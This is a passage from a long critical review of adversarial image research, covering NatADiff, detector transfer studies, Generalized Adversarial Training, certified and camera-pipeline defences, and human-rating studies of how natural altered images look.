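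The choice of wrong label also helps the untargeted version. Picking the most similar category often means swapping one dog breed for another, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. ImageNet-A excludes such mistakes by design.

To check the labels, 22 people each viewed 60 NatADiff images drawn from 148 easily recognised categories. They reported the intended category in 91% of cases, the wrong one in 7% and neither in 2%. About 9% of the images were therefore not clear adversarial examples, and the share could be higher in categories the test left out.

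### Do the generated images resemble natural errors?

Collins and colleagues claim that NatADiff's images resemble natural errors more closely than images made by classifier guidance alone. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this is true of the targeted version, whose images are at a distance of 77.3 from ImageNet-A, compared with 92.4 for classifier guidance alone. The untargeted version's images are at a distance of 95.9, farther than recoloured photographs (85.5) and slightly farther than ordinary photographs (94.7).

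They attribute the difference between their two versions to the choice of label. Natural errors often mix features of unrelated categories, and random labels make the generator do the same, which somewhat lowers image quality. Similar labels produce better images with less mixing. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that resemblance to ImageNet-A is not what makes the images transfer, since the version that transfers better resembles ImageNet-A less.

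The table contradicts their other explanation, that images made by Natural Color Fool and similar attacks are close to ImageNet-A only because their source photographs were. The unaltered photographs in the table are those sources, from the ImageNet-compatible set, and Natural Color Fool, DiffAttack and ACA all brought them closer to ImageNet-A.

The number of images also complicates comparisons with NatADiff. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 NatADiff images for each main experiment, whereas earlier tests of the colour attacks used 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet-compatible set. Small collections inflate the Fréchet distance. With the same settings, targeted NatADiff scored 77.3 with 2,000 images, 212.0 with 150 and 282.7 with 50. If the inflation is inversely proportional to the number of images, the first two figures imply that 1,000 images would score about 11 points higher than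 2,000. If the recoloured set contains only 1,000 images, correcting for this difference would erase NatADiff's lead of 8.2 points.

The method's central idea, steering towards the overlap of two categories, has little effect on this measure. Turning it off raised the distance only from 77.3 to 78.9, while leaving out the image transformations raised it to 81.7. Most of the advantage over plain classifier guidance must come from other parts of the method, such as the resampling or the strength and timing of the gradient.

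Whether targeted NatADiff comes closer to ImageNet-A than recolouring depends on the surrogate. With ViT-H, a large transformer, recolouring came closer, at a distance of 86.4, compared with 93.5 for targeted NatADiff and 96.2 for untargeted NatADiff. Many of the targeted images had visible flaws, which Collins and colleagues say inflated their success rate.

A short distance to ImageNet-A may also have causes unrelated to natural errors. ImageNet-A covers only 200 categories, so a collection with a similar mix of objects should score better than one spread over all 1,000. The distance is computed from Inception-v3's features, so pictures that confuse that model may also score as similar, whatever caused the confusion. Ordinary photographs from the same 200 categories, some of them blurred or shrunk, would be a useful control. If they came as close to ImageNet-A as NatADiff does, NatADiff's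 score of 77.3 would be no evidence that it had reproduced the causes of natural errors.

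## Does a detector or defence built for one kind work on the others?

A detector or defence built for one kind of adversarial image works only partly on the others. Detectors trained on optimised noise recognise altered grain fairly well, but detectors trained on colour shifts recognise hardly any other kind. Adversarial training against optimised noise gives little or no protection against colour shifts.

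### The 2022 detector study

Agarwal and colleagues trained detectors on one kind of adversarial image and tested them on the others. They picked 3,000 photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set as clean images and used eight adversarial sets of the same size. Three attacks supplied the optimised noise: FGSM takes a single step along the classifier's gradient, PGD takes many small ones, and DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest category boundary. The other five sets were ImageNet-A, ImageNet-A-Plus, colour shifts, NI+ and NI−. The noise and colour attacks targeted a VGG network.

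The detectors were five networks already trained on ImageNet (VGG16, DenseNet121, MobileNet, InceptionV3 and Xception). Each network's early layers were fixed, and the rest were retrained, with new final layers, to sort images into clean and adversarial. Half of each set was used for training and half for testing.

The detectors did well on the kind of image they were trained on. VGG16's AUC averaged 93.0% over the eight kinds and exceeded 96% for colour shifts. Detection of NI+ and NI− was almost perfect, and DeepFool was the hardest kind to detect.

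AUCs for unfamiliar kinds were much lower. The table averages them over the five networks:

| Trained on | Tested on ImageNet-A | PGD noise | NI+ | NI− | Colour shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | – | 54.2% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 56.0% |
| PGD noise | 68.9% | – | 82.0% | 77.1% | 71.1% |
| NI+ | 74.7% | 63.3% | – | 71.7% | 59.1% |
| NI− | 76.2% | 63.3% | 73.1% | – | 60.6% |
| Colour shift | 51.7% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.4% | – |

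Even a detector with an AUC of 75% would make a poor filter. If the suspicion scores of clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the clean images catches only about a quarter of the adversarial ones.

Detectors transferred best between closely related sets. Those trained on PGD scored 97.9% on FGSM but only 66.3% on DeepFool. Those trained on ImageNet-A scored 94.3% on ImageNet-A-Plus, but ImageNet-A-Plus consists of crops from ImageNet-A, so the detectors may have been trained on some of the same photographs.

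Training a detector on several related kinds at once, with a separate label for each, helped a little. A detector trained on both ImageNet-A sets classified natural adversaries with 90.1% accuracy, 1.6 percentage points higher than that of a detector trained on ImageNet-A alone.

### Do natural and semantic adversaries share characteristics?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that natural and semantic adversaries "share characteristics" that let a detector trained on one work on the other. Their results for the two noise attacks, NI+ and NI−, support this. Detectors trained on either attack scored about 75% on ImageNet-A, and detectors trained on ImageNet-A did better on NI+ and NI− than on any optimised noise.

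Colour shifts do not fit the conclusion. Detectors trained on them averaged 51.7% on ImageNet-A, close to chance, and the individual networks disagreed widely:

| Detector trained on colour shifts | AUC on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 62.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 51.2% |
| Xception | 42.1% |
| MobileNet | 31.7% |

MobileNet scored well below chance, so it usually rated ImageNet-A photographs as less suspicious than clean ones. It had learned something that separates the two sets, but in the opposite direction from VGG16. If colour-shifted images and natural errors shared a characteristic, most of the detectors should have deviated from chance in the same direction.

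The link between natural and semantic adversaries therefore depends on the noise attacks, and detectors transfer poorly even within the semantic group. Those trained on colour shifts scored 55.1% on NI+ and 52.4% on NI−, and transfer in the other direction was only slightly better. This is unsurprising, since a hue shift changes colours throughout the picture, while the noise attacks mostly change edges.

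A detector trained on NI+ does not always work on NI−, or the reverse, either. DenseNet121 scored over 91% in both directions, but Xception scored 46.8% and 40.2%. The two attacks have roughly opposite effects, since one sharpens the picture and the other blurs it. The networks may differ so much because some learn to flag only unusually sharp edges, and so rate a blurred picture as especially clean, while others learn to flag any unusual edge and catch both attacks.

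Detectors trained on PGD noise were the best at detecting semantic adversaries. They scored 11 to 15 points higher than detectors trained on ImageNet-A on all three semantic sets. By that measure, semantic adversaries have more in common with optimised noise than with natural errors. But detectors trained on NI+ scored 74.7% on ImageNet-A and only 63.3% on PGD, which suggests the opposite. How well a detector transfers depends on which features it learns as well as on how similar the two kinds of image are, so transfer is a poor measure of similarity.

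### The photographs come from different places

The results on ImageNet-A may have a simpler explanation. The clean images and the originals of all the altered ones come from the ImageNet validation set, whereas the ImageNet-A photographs come from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and cover only 200 categories instead of 1,000. A detector trained to separate ImageNet-A from the clean set could therefore learn differences in compression, framing or subject matter without learning anything about why classifiers fail. This is an inference from the study's design, and the study did not test it.

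The clean set also contains natural errors. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels about 76% of the ImageNet validation set correctly, so it would misclassify about 700 of 3,000 randomly chosen photographs. By Collins and colleagues' definition, those 700 are natural adversarial examples for that network, but the detectors were trained to classify them as clean.

Detectors trained on NI+ could not have learned to recognise the source in this way, because all their training images began as ImageNet photographs. But the source could still affect their results. If they learned to respond to sharpness, and photographs from iNaturalist or Flickr tend to differ in sharpness from those in ImageNet, they would flag the ImageNet-A photographs whether or not a classifier misclassified them.

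When Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, they discarded tens of thousands of photographs from the same websites because ResNet-50 labelled them correctly. These photographs could in principle serve as a control. A detector that flags them as often as the kept ones is responding to their source. If it scores the kept photographs higher, it is responding to something connected with ResNet-50's errors, but this comparison would require the same final selection by hand for both groups.

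The altered images need a similar control. The colour attack produces many recoloured pictures that the classifier still labels correctly before finding one that it mislabels. If a detector flags the correctly labelled pictures as often as the mislabelled ones, it detects recolouring in general. That might still be useful, but it would also raise false alarms on photos with harmless filters.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

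Newer detectors use models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a written phrase. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) compares each image with a fixed list of general phrases in seven groups and computes 43 numbers from the scores. These numbers measure how strongly the image matches each group, whether related phrases get similar scores, how far the pattern of scores departs from that of clean images, and how much it changes when the image is slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast. A small network then uses them to classify the image.

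A detector trained on PGD noise scored AUCs of 90.1% to 99.8% on four other attacks, across three image collections and three versions of the underlying model. Three of the attacks add optimised noise. The fourth, Flow, bends the image by moving its pixels, and the detector scored between 90.1% and 96.6% on it.

This detector transferred far better than most of the 2022 detectors, but it was not tested on colour shifts, extracted noise or ImageNet-A. It also did worse when the attacker took it into account, with an average AUC of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten categories. Under the same procedure, four older detectors, which look for images at unusual positions in the model's feature space, averaged only 64.8% to 75.2%.

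The method's blur step seems unlikely to work on statistically natural adversaries. Optimised noise is often fragile, so a slight blur can change the model's response sharply. But a tennis court in the background that misleads a classifier will still be there after the blur. The comparison with clean images might help more, since many ImageNet-A photographs are unusual, but it could also flag unusual photographs that the model labels correctly.

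Low confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a simple detector that flags an image when the model's top category gets a low score. On Tiny ImageNet it beat their own detector in six of 15 comparisons, but on STL-10 its AUC was as low as 58.3%. The simple detector would also miss natural errors that a classifier makes with high confidence, such as the candle labelled "jack-o'-lantern".

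### Noise training tested on colour

A defence that makes the classifier more robust does not need to recognise the attack. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training against pixel noise also protects against changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. They then trained networks against all of these together, which they call Generalized Adversarial Training (GAT).

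The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks. "Five changes" combines everything except pixel noise, and "all six" adds the noise:

| Images and training | Clean | Hue | Five changes | Pixel noise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise only | 87.0% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, GAT | 82.1% | 80.6% | 66.6% | 41.9% | 21.8% |
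| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise only | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, GAT | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

Training against noise made the networks worse at handling the other changes. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of this. Among the ImageNet photographs that each network labelled correctly before the attack, the hue attack fooled the ordinary network on 34.3% and the noise-trained one on 39.9%. A second noise-trained network, trained with a faster method, failed on 49.3%.

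In Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 experiment, noise training instead helped slightly. Their attack was also much more damaging than the one by Hsiung and colleagues, which allows any hue but searches for it with ten gradient steps. Such a search can easily stop at a colour only slightly worse for the classifier than its neighbours. On CIFAR-10, it fooled their ordinary ResNet-50 on 14.4% of the images the model had first labelled correctly, about the same success rate as a single random hue shift in the 2018 experiment. GAT's accuracy of 80.6% under the hue attack would therefore probably fall if the search were longer.

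### How Generalized Adversarial Training works

Throughout training, GAT makes images that combine several changes. It can shift hue to anywhere on the colour wheel, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, raise or lower brightness by up to a fifth of its range, and rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees. Pixel noise stays within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The order of the changes can affect how often an attack succeeds. Noise designed for a yellow lemon may stop working once the lemon is recoloured turquoise, whereas noise added after the recolouring is designed for the final image. When Hsiung and colleagues attacked the noise-trained ImageNet network, a hue change followed by noise succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 64.6% for noise followed by a hue change. For the GAT network, the order made almost no difference (60.9% and 60.8%).

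The attack can search for a damaging order as follows:

1. Apply the changes in some starting order, following the classifier's gradient to choose the strength of each.
2. Give every change a weight for every position in the order, and make a blended image in which all the changes contribute to each position according to their weights.
3. Increase the weights that raise the classifier's error, then rescale them so that the weights for each change, and for each position, sum to one.
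4. Turn the weights back into a definite order and repeat, up to five times.

Training starts with a network that already resists pixel noise, because starting from scratch was unstable. The CIFAR-10 network in the table was trained with the order search. On ImageNet, using random orders saved time, but training still took about three days on 64 graphics processors.

GAT greatly improves accuracy under the five combined changes, but it lowers accuracy under pixel noise by seven or eight points. This is a milder form of the conflict Xie and colleagues found between defences against noise and defences against colour changes. Accuracy under all six changes is still only 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet.

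Training on random examples would take less computation than training on optimised ones, but it gives less protection. Hsiung and colleagues further trained another noise-resistant network on random combinations of the semantic changes. Its accuracy under the five combined changes was 47.5%, compared with 67% to 68% for GAT networks of the same design.

Results for such defences depend heavily on how strong the test attack is. *Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier version of the same combined attack, which left Madry and colleagues' noise-trained CIFAR-10 network with 16.1% accuracy under all six changes. The later version left what appears to be the same network with 3.7%.

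Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading noise-resistant models by accuracy under combined attacks and compared this with their ranking under noise alone. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.38. They take this as evidence that noise tests don't fully measure robustness. That is probably true, but ten models are too few to show it by comparing rankings. The rankings from two versions of their combined attack correlated at only 0.16, so much of the disagreement may be chance.

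### Training on everyday changes

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) tried the opposite in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, training on ordinary changes and then testing on optimised noise. They used six ordinary changes: elastic distortion, a wave-like distortion, a large dot covering part of the picture, random noise, blur and reduced saturation. They adjusted the strength of each change, and of an optimised noise attack, until it lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

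Adversarial training helped against the optimised noise but generally increased the losses from the everyday changes, sometimes doubling them. Training on any of the six everyday changes also helped against the noise. It removed the 10-point loss on collections of bird and car photographs and reduced the loss to two or three points on two other collections.

Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, extended the work to a sixth collection and found some exceptions. On STL-10, for instance, adversarial training did help against several everyday changes. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on four of the changes together. The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary network on clean images, in percentage points:

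| Test images | Ordinary network | Network trained on four changes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | +1.6 |
| Optimised noise | About −10 | +1.4 |
| Reduced saturation | About −10 | −0.2 |
| Random noise | About −10 | −1.7 |
| Blur, absent from training | About −10 | −3.6 |
| Wave distortion, absent from training | About −10 | −5.1 |

Matching the attacks by the damage they do makes the comparison fair, but it also makes the optimised noise extremely weak. In this experiment, the mean squared change was 0.02 for the optimised noise and about 270 for reduced saturation. If both figures use the 0–255 scale, the noise typically changed each value by about 0.14 of a step, and saving the picture as whole numbers would probably erase it. By contrast, noise within the usual limit reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero in tests by Hsiung and colleagues. The matched comparison therefore gives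 little reason to expect that training on everyday changes would stop a serious noise attack.

The saturation test is also mild because it blends the picture with a black-and-white copy, which never introduces a wrong colour. A network could pass this test and still misclassify a picture of a turquoise lemon.

### Guarantees for colour and brightness

A better search might still find an error that all these tests missed. Certified defences instead prove that no change within a stated range can alter the label. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Because the noise blurs the boundaries between categories, the vote cannot change abruptly when the image changes slightly. *TSS* (2020) explains that this method does not work for changes of brightness or contrast, because they move the image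 much too far in pixel distance.

The remedy is to randomise the property that the attacker controls. To protect against changes in brightness, for example, the classifier votes on copies with random brightness shifts. If those shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label would get a share p of all possible votes, where p is above one half, then no brightness shift smaller than

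σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the same function that gave the distance to an error under camera noise. With σ = 0.6, a guarantee for shifts of up to 0.4 requires the winning label to get about 75% of the votes. This assumes that brightness values can move freely, without reaching the limits of black and white.

*General Lipschitz* (2023) reports a certified accuracy of 62% for contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4 combined with brightness shifts of up to 0.4. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier provably labels correctly throughout the range. The guarantee weakens quickly when more changes are combined. Adding horizontal and vertical movement of up to 15 pixels reduced certified accuracy to 6%, even with narrower ranges for contrast and brightness.

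Certifying a classifier against hue shifts should be unusually easy, because hue forms a circle. Suppose the classifier votes on 360 copies of a photograph, each shifted one degree further in hue than the last. If an attacker first shifts the photograph's hue by any whole number of degrees, the classifier gets the same 360 pictures in a different order, so the vote stays the same, rounding aside. But the vote takes 360 times as much computation as classifying one picture, does not cover changes in saturation, and discards any evidence in the photograph's original hue.

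Robustness to the altered grain is harder to certify than robustness to brightness shifts. The brightness guarantee works because two successive shifts equal one larger shift. Subtracting a CiPer residue blends a photograph with its filtered copy, and repeating that step does not generally give another blend of the same form. Two Gaussian blurs combine into one larger Gaussian blur, but most other blurs do not combine this way. *GSmooth* (2022) extends certification to several of these other blurs, including defocus and zoom blur, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes.

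Such guarantees don't help with statistically natural adversarial examples, because a certificate protects a correct label against changes to an image, and the classifier mislabels these photographs from the start. The vote could even certify the wrong answer, by proving that the label for the lemon on the tennis court stays "tennis ball" at every permitted brightness.

### Passing the image through a camera pipeline

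Some defences try to clean an image before the classifier receives it. In *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021), a neural network estimates the raw sensor readings that could have produced the image. Two image signal processors, one a second neural network and the other a conventional program, each turn these readings back into a finished image. The defence then blends the two images, with a weight of 0.7 for the network's output and 0.3 for the program's. The networks were trained on 20,000 pairs of raw and finished images taken with a phone and a professional camera.

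The idea is that optimised noise does not look like anything a sensor would record, so it should not survive conversion to raw sensor readings. A ResNet-101 behind this defence correctly labelled 66.2% of ImageNet pictures with PGD noise at 4/255, compared with 50.1% for the best of six other cleaning methods. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when Zhang and colleagues trained the networks on artificial raw images instead of real camera data, and to 50.9% when they converted the pictures only to a late stage of camera processing rather than back to raw readings.

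The defence works partly because gradients cannot pass through the conventional processor, which makes the attacker's calculations harder. Against BPDA, an attack designed to get round such obstacles, its accuracy was 38.9%, while no other cleaning method exceeded 6.4%.

Zhang and colleagues tested only attacks that add optimised noise, so the defence's effect on the other kinds can only be inferred. It should do little against a hue shift. A sensor can record a turquoise lemon, so the estimated raw data would describe one and the finished picture would show it. White balance would not reverse the change either, because the 120-degree shift moves the peel's red value into the green channel, green into blue and blue into red, while white balance only makes each channel stronger or weaker.

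The defence might suit altered grain better, because its first network also trained on pictures with random noise and learned to recover clean raw data from them. But a CiPer residue is mostly edges, and a camera could as plausibly produce a slightly blurred or sharpened lemon as a turquoise one. The photograph of the lemon on the tennis court has no added pattern to remove, so the defence should return it much the same, with the tennis court still in it.

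## Do people find the altered images natural?

People mostly do not find the altered images natural, at least when they are looking for signs of editing. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues asked 346 people to rate pictures from three colour attacks and three attacks that use diffusion models. On average, the participants rated the pictures from every attack as much less real than ordinary photographs. Natural Color Fool, which borrows its colours from real objects, scored worst, below even the uniform colour shift.

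### A definition that includes the viewer

Fazlija and colleagues start from a photograph x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f gets right. A changed version x′, made without a limit on pixel distance, is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- People give x′ the same label as x.
- The classifier gives x′ a different label.
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

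R is a person's rating of how real or modified a picture looks, E is the average, and Δ is the largest difference allowed, which is 0.2 on a scale from −2 to +2.

The last condition compares altered pictures with the collection that the originals came from. ImageNet pictures are often old, small and badly lit, so an altered picture with the same flaws can still pass. Because the condition uses averages across an attack's pictures, an attack could pass even if a few of them looked absurd.

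Raters did not name the object in each picture, so the study tests whether the pictures look plausible but not whether they keep their original meaning. This limitation matters most for ACA, a diffusion attack whose pictures Fazlija and colleagues themselves describe as only vaguely resembling the originals.

### How the study worked

The victim model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel noise of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues picked 2,966 photographs that this model classified correctly with high confidence. Each showed a single ImageNet object and had no obvious watermark, filter or other edit. They ran every attack on all the photographs and kept the altered images that fooled the model.

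The design developed from a prototype, *How Real Is Real?* (2024). Raters came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to pass a colour-blindness test and then pick out the edited picture in at least five of six practice pairs. In the main part, each person rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 pictures altered by one attack, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

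Raters saw six more pictures as attention checks. Three were badly corrupted, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who failed two or more was excluded. Of the 128 people invited to rate the colour-shifted pictures, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the practice pairs and 5 failed the attention checks. Another 16 never started, gave up at once or had technical trouble, which left 74 raters.

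### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

If an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between two averages, that does not show they are the same. Suppose a small group rates altered pictures 0.5 points lower than real ones, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to 1.3. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the study is too small to rule out a gap of more than a full step on the scale.

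Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than 0.2, and the attack passes only if the data rule this out in both directions. At the 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. With a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13, so the attack passes. It also passes with a gap of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.03, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

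Fazlija and colleagues based the margin of 0.2 on how much average ratings vary between groups of raters. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each of the first three experiments. In the colour-shift experiment, the groups' average rating for real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, which is within 0.2 of the overall average of 0.92. Because the margin reflects chance variation, a difference of 0.2 may or may not matter to a viewer.

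### No attack passed

The table gives the share of the 2,966 photographs on which each attack fooled the victim, followed by the average ratings:

| Attack | Success rate | Altered pictures | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
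| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the 0.2 margin. The p-value for the hypothesis that real photographs score at least 0.2 higher was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would give very strong evidence of a gap larger than 0.2. Failing the equivalence test would not be enough to show a difference, because a small study can fail one even when no difference exists.

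AdvPP, the best of the six, comes from *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023). It fine-tunes a diffusion model on the photograph under attack to produce close variants of it, then steers the model with the classifier's gradient. Its pictures tend to have slightly sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. Raters in this experiment were also less sure about the real photographs and took about 23 minutes on average, against 18 or 19 for the first four attacks, so they probably found the edits harder to spot.

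Colour shift, the simplest of the colour attacks, looked more natural to people than the others. Fazlija and colleagues describe the colour-shifted pictures as often slightly grey, whereas cAdv added distinct patches of colour and Natural Color Fool often tinted the whole image strongly.

A seventh attack, from *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), uses several other models to make its pictures and is designed to change each photograph as little as possible. Its altered pictures scored −0.52 and the real photographs 0.49. That gap of 1.01 is the smallest of all, but the attack fooled the victim model on only 108 photographs (3.6%).

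### Success came with visible changes

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that an attack's success rate does not correlate with how well its changes escape notice. However, their main results for six attacks suggest that more successful attacks are easier to notice. The rank correlation between success rate and how modified the images looked is 0.83. Six attacks are too few to be sure, but the pattern fits the earlier cAdv experiments, where freer recolouring was more effective but looked less real.

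The choice of pictures may exaggerate this pattern, because raters saw only successful attacks. The colour shift fooled the victim model on about 420 photographs, perhaps mostly ones where a mild change was enough. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,730, including many where the colour shift failed. A fairer comparison would use ratings only for photographs on which every attack succeeded.

The colour shift's success rate of 14.2% seems to conflict with the 2018 experiment, in which the same 1,000-trial search reduced a noise-trained CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 8.4%. The new study's pictures were larger and among the easiest for the model under attack, which probably explains much of the difference. The errors were also specific to that model, since an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.3% of the colour-shifted pictures that the noise-trained one had mislabelled.

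### The clash with the Fréchet distance

Fazlija and colleagues also compared each attack's pictures with the real photographs by Fréchet distance, using features from DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3. Natural Color Fool had the best score and AdvPP the worst. The full ranking is the exact reverse of the raters' ranking of the altered pictures:

| Attack | Pictures supplied (approximate) | Fréchet distance | Kernel distance | Human rating |
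|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | −1.16 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | −1.67 |
| Uniform colour shift | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | −1.06 |
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | −0.52 |

They take this as a warning against relying on automated measures. But the order of the distances follows the number of pictures, except for cAdv. These counts are the success rates multiplied by 2,966, and they add up to almost exactly the 6,924 altered pictures the study reports.

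The Fréchet distance is biased upward for small collections, which could produce this pattern. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, which should be almost no distance apart. With 10,000 images, the estimate was still about 8.1 and falling. According to the paper, no unbiased estimator of this distance exists.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, correct for the bias by computing the distance at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. *ArtFID* (2022) describes the method as plotting the distance against 1/N, where N is the number of images, fitting a straight line and finding its value where 1/N is zero. The smallest sample used has 5,000 images, more than were available for any of the six attacks.

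Across the six attacks, the Fréchet distance has a correlation of 0.95 with 1/N, where N is the sample size, so sample size could account for most of the differences in distance. An attack that changes pictures drastically fools the model more often, so it supplies more pictures, and a larger sample gets a lower distance. The distance and the raters could then rank the attacks in opposite orders even if the distance measured realism well in samples of equal size. This is an inference from the published figures, and Fazlija and colleagues did not test it.

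The kernel distance, which compares the same features differently and does have an unbiased estimator, supports the inference. It ranks the colour shift first and AdvPP second, and raters also put these two attacks at the top. Its ranking of the other attacks still differs from the raters' because it places Natural Color Fool and cAdv well ahead of ACA and DiffAttack.

The range of categories may be a problem as well as the number of pictures. AdvPP's 240 pictures cover at most 240 categories, while the real photographs cover nearly 1,000, so the collections would differ even if AdvPP had changed nothing. Measuring the distance for 240 random pictures from each attack, and for the unaltered originals of AdvPP's pictures, would separate these effects.

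### Scores for single pictures

Measures that score one picture at a time avoid most of the sample-size problem, but they do not match human judgement well either. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such measures with the raters' scores. The best overall, TOPIQ, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with human ratings for colour-shifted pictures, 0.27 for DiffAttack and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks.

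Having few scores per picture may explain some of these low correlations. Natural Color Fool's 1,839 pictures received 3,050 scores, fewer than two each, so each picture's average is very noisy, whereas the colour-shifted pictures had nearly nine scores each. But TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.10 on AdvPP's pictures, which had about ten scores each.

Altered images can score higher than the originals on measures of attractiveness, as ColorFool's did on NIMA. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) also reports higher aesthetic scores for its attacked images than for clean ones.

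Fazlija and colleagues also gave the rating task to the vision-language model GPT-4o, using a prompt based on the instructions for human raters. GPT-4o gave real photographs an average of 1.81, much higher than people did. DiffAttack scored −1.51, Natural Color Fool −1.50, cAdv −1.41, the colour shift −0.91 and ACA −0.63. AdvPP scored 0.50, and GPT-4o gave only 29.5% of AdvPP's pictures a negative rating.

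GPT-4o rated AdvPP pictures 1.31 lower on average than real photographs, a wider gap than the 1.11 for people. A threshold suited to this model might therefore catch many more of the altered pictures than the threshold of zero, which makes the model look poor at detecting them. Rating a full set of 2,966 pictures would cost about $5 with GPT-4o, compared with about £215 for a human study, so the model could be useful as a first check.

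### Why the attack papers report better results

The Natural Color Fool paper had no human raters, but Bhattad and colleagues asked people to judge cAdv images. With the settings the later study also used, workers chose the altered image as the realistic one in 47.3% of trials, close to chance.

The way the pictures were paired probably helped cAdv. Bhattad and colleagues used 200 altered pictures but 600 different pairs per attack. At most 200 pairs can have matched a picture with its own original, so at least 400 must have shown two different photographs. Workers then seem to have chosen partly by subject. Even when the only change was faint optimised noise, they preferred the altered picture 75% of the time for mergansers (a kind of duck) and 27% of the time for photocopiers. Choosing by subject pulls the average towards 50%, however visible the editing is. The test could still detect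 large changes, since much stronger noise lowered the overall score from 49.7% to 33.2%.

The procedure came partly from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018), which tested an attack that distorts an image by moving its pixels. In that study, people saw an original and its altered version side by side for two seconds and chose the altered one as more realistic in 47.0% of trials. Small flaws are hard to find in so short a time. Fazlija and colleagues set no such limit, and their raters spent an average of six to eight seconds on each picture.

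The question also matters. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* showed people an original beside its altered version and asked which one a computer had modified. The table gives the share of pairs in which they wrongly picked the original, so 50% would again mean that they could not tell:

| Attack | Wrong choices |
|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 2.6% |
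| ColorFool | 6.7% |
| Adversarial Color Enhancement | 11.2% |
| cAdv | 16.9% |
| AdvPP, three strengths | 25.4% to 31.2% |

AdvPP's inventors ran this study, so they had an interest in the outcome. But the three older attacks that Zhao and colleagues also tested (cAdv, the colour filter and ColorFool) ranked in the same order in both studies.

Fazlija and colleagues suggest that their noise-trained victim model may have forced the attacks to make stronger changes than in the original papers, and that the examples in those papers may have been selected to look good. Either could have contributed, but the noise-trained victim cannot be the whole explanation. Natural Color Fool's pictures were just as obvious when the victim was an ordinary ResNet-50, and cAdv's score fell from 47.3% to 16.9% even though the victim was an ordinary ResNet-50 both times.

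Fazlija and colleagues give another argument that their choice of target model did not determine the results. They counted how many of four ordinary models each altered picture also fooled, and found almost no correlation between that count and the picture's human rating (−0.16 to 0.08, depending on the attack). But they made all those pictures to fool the same robust model, so the test cannot show how natural an attack's pictures look when the target model is easier to fool.

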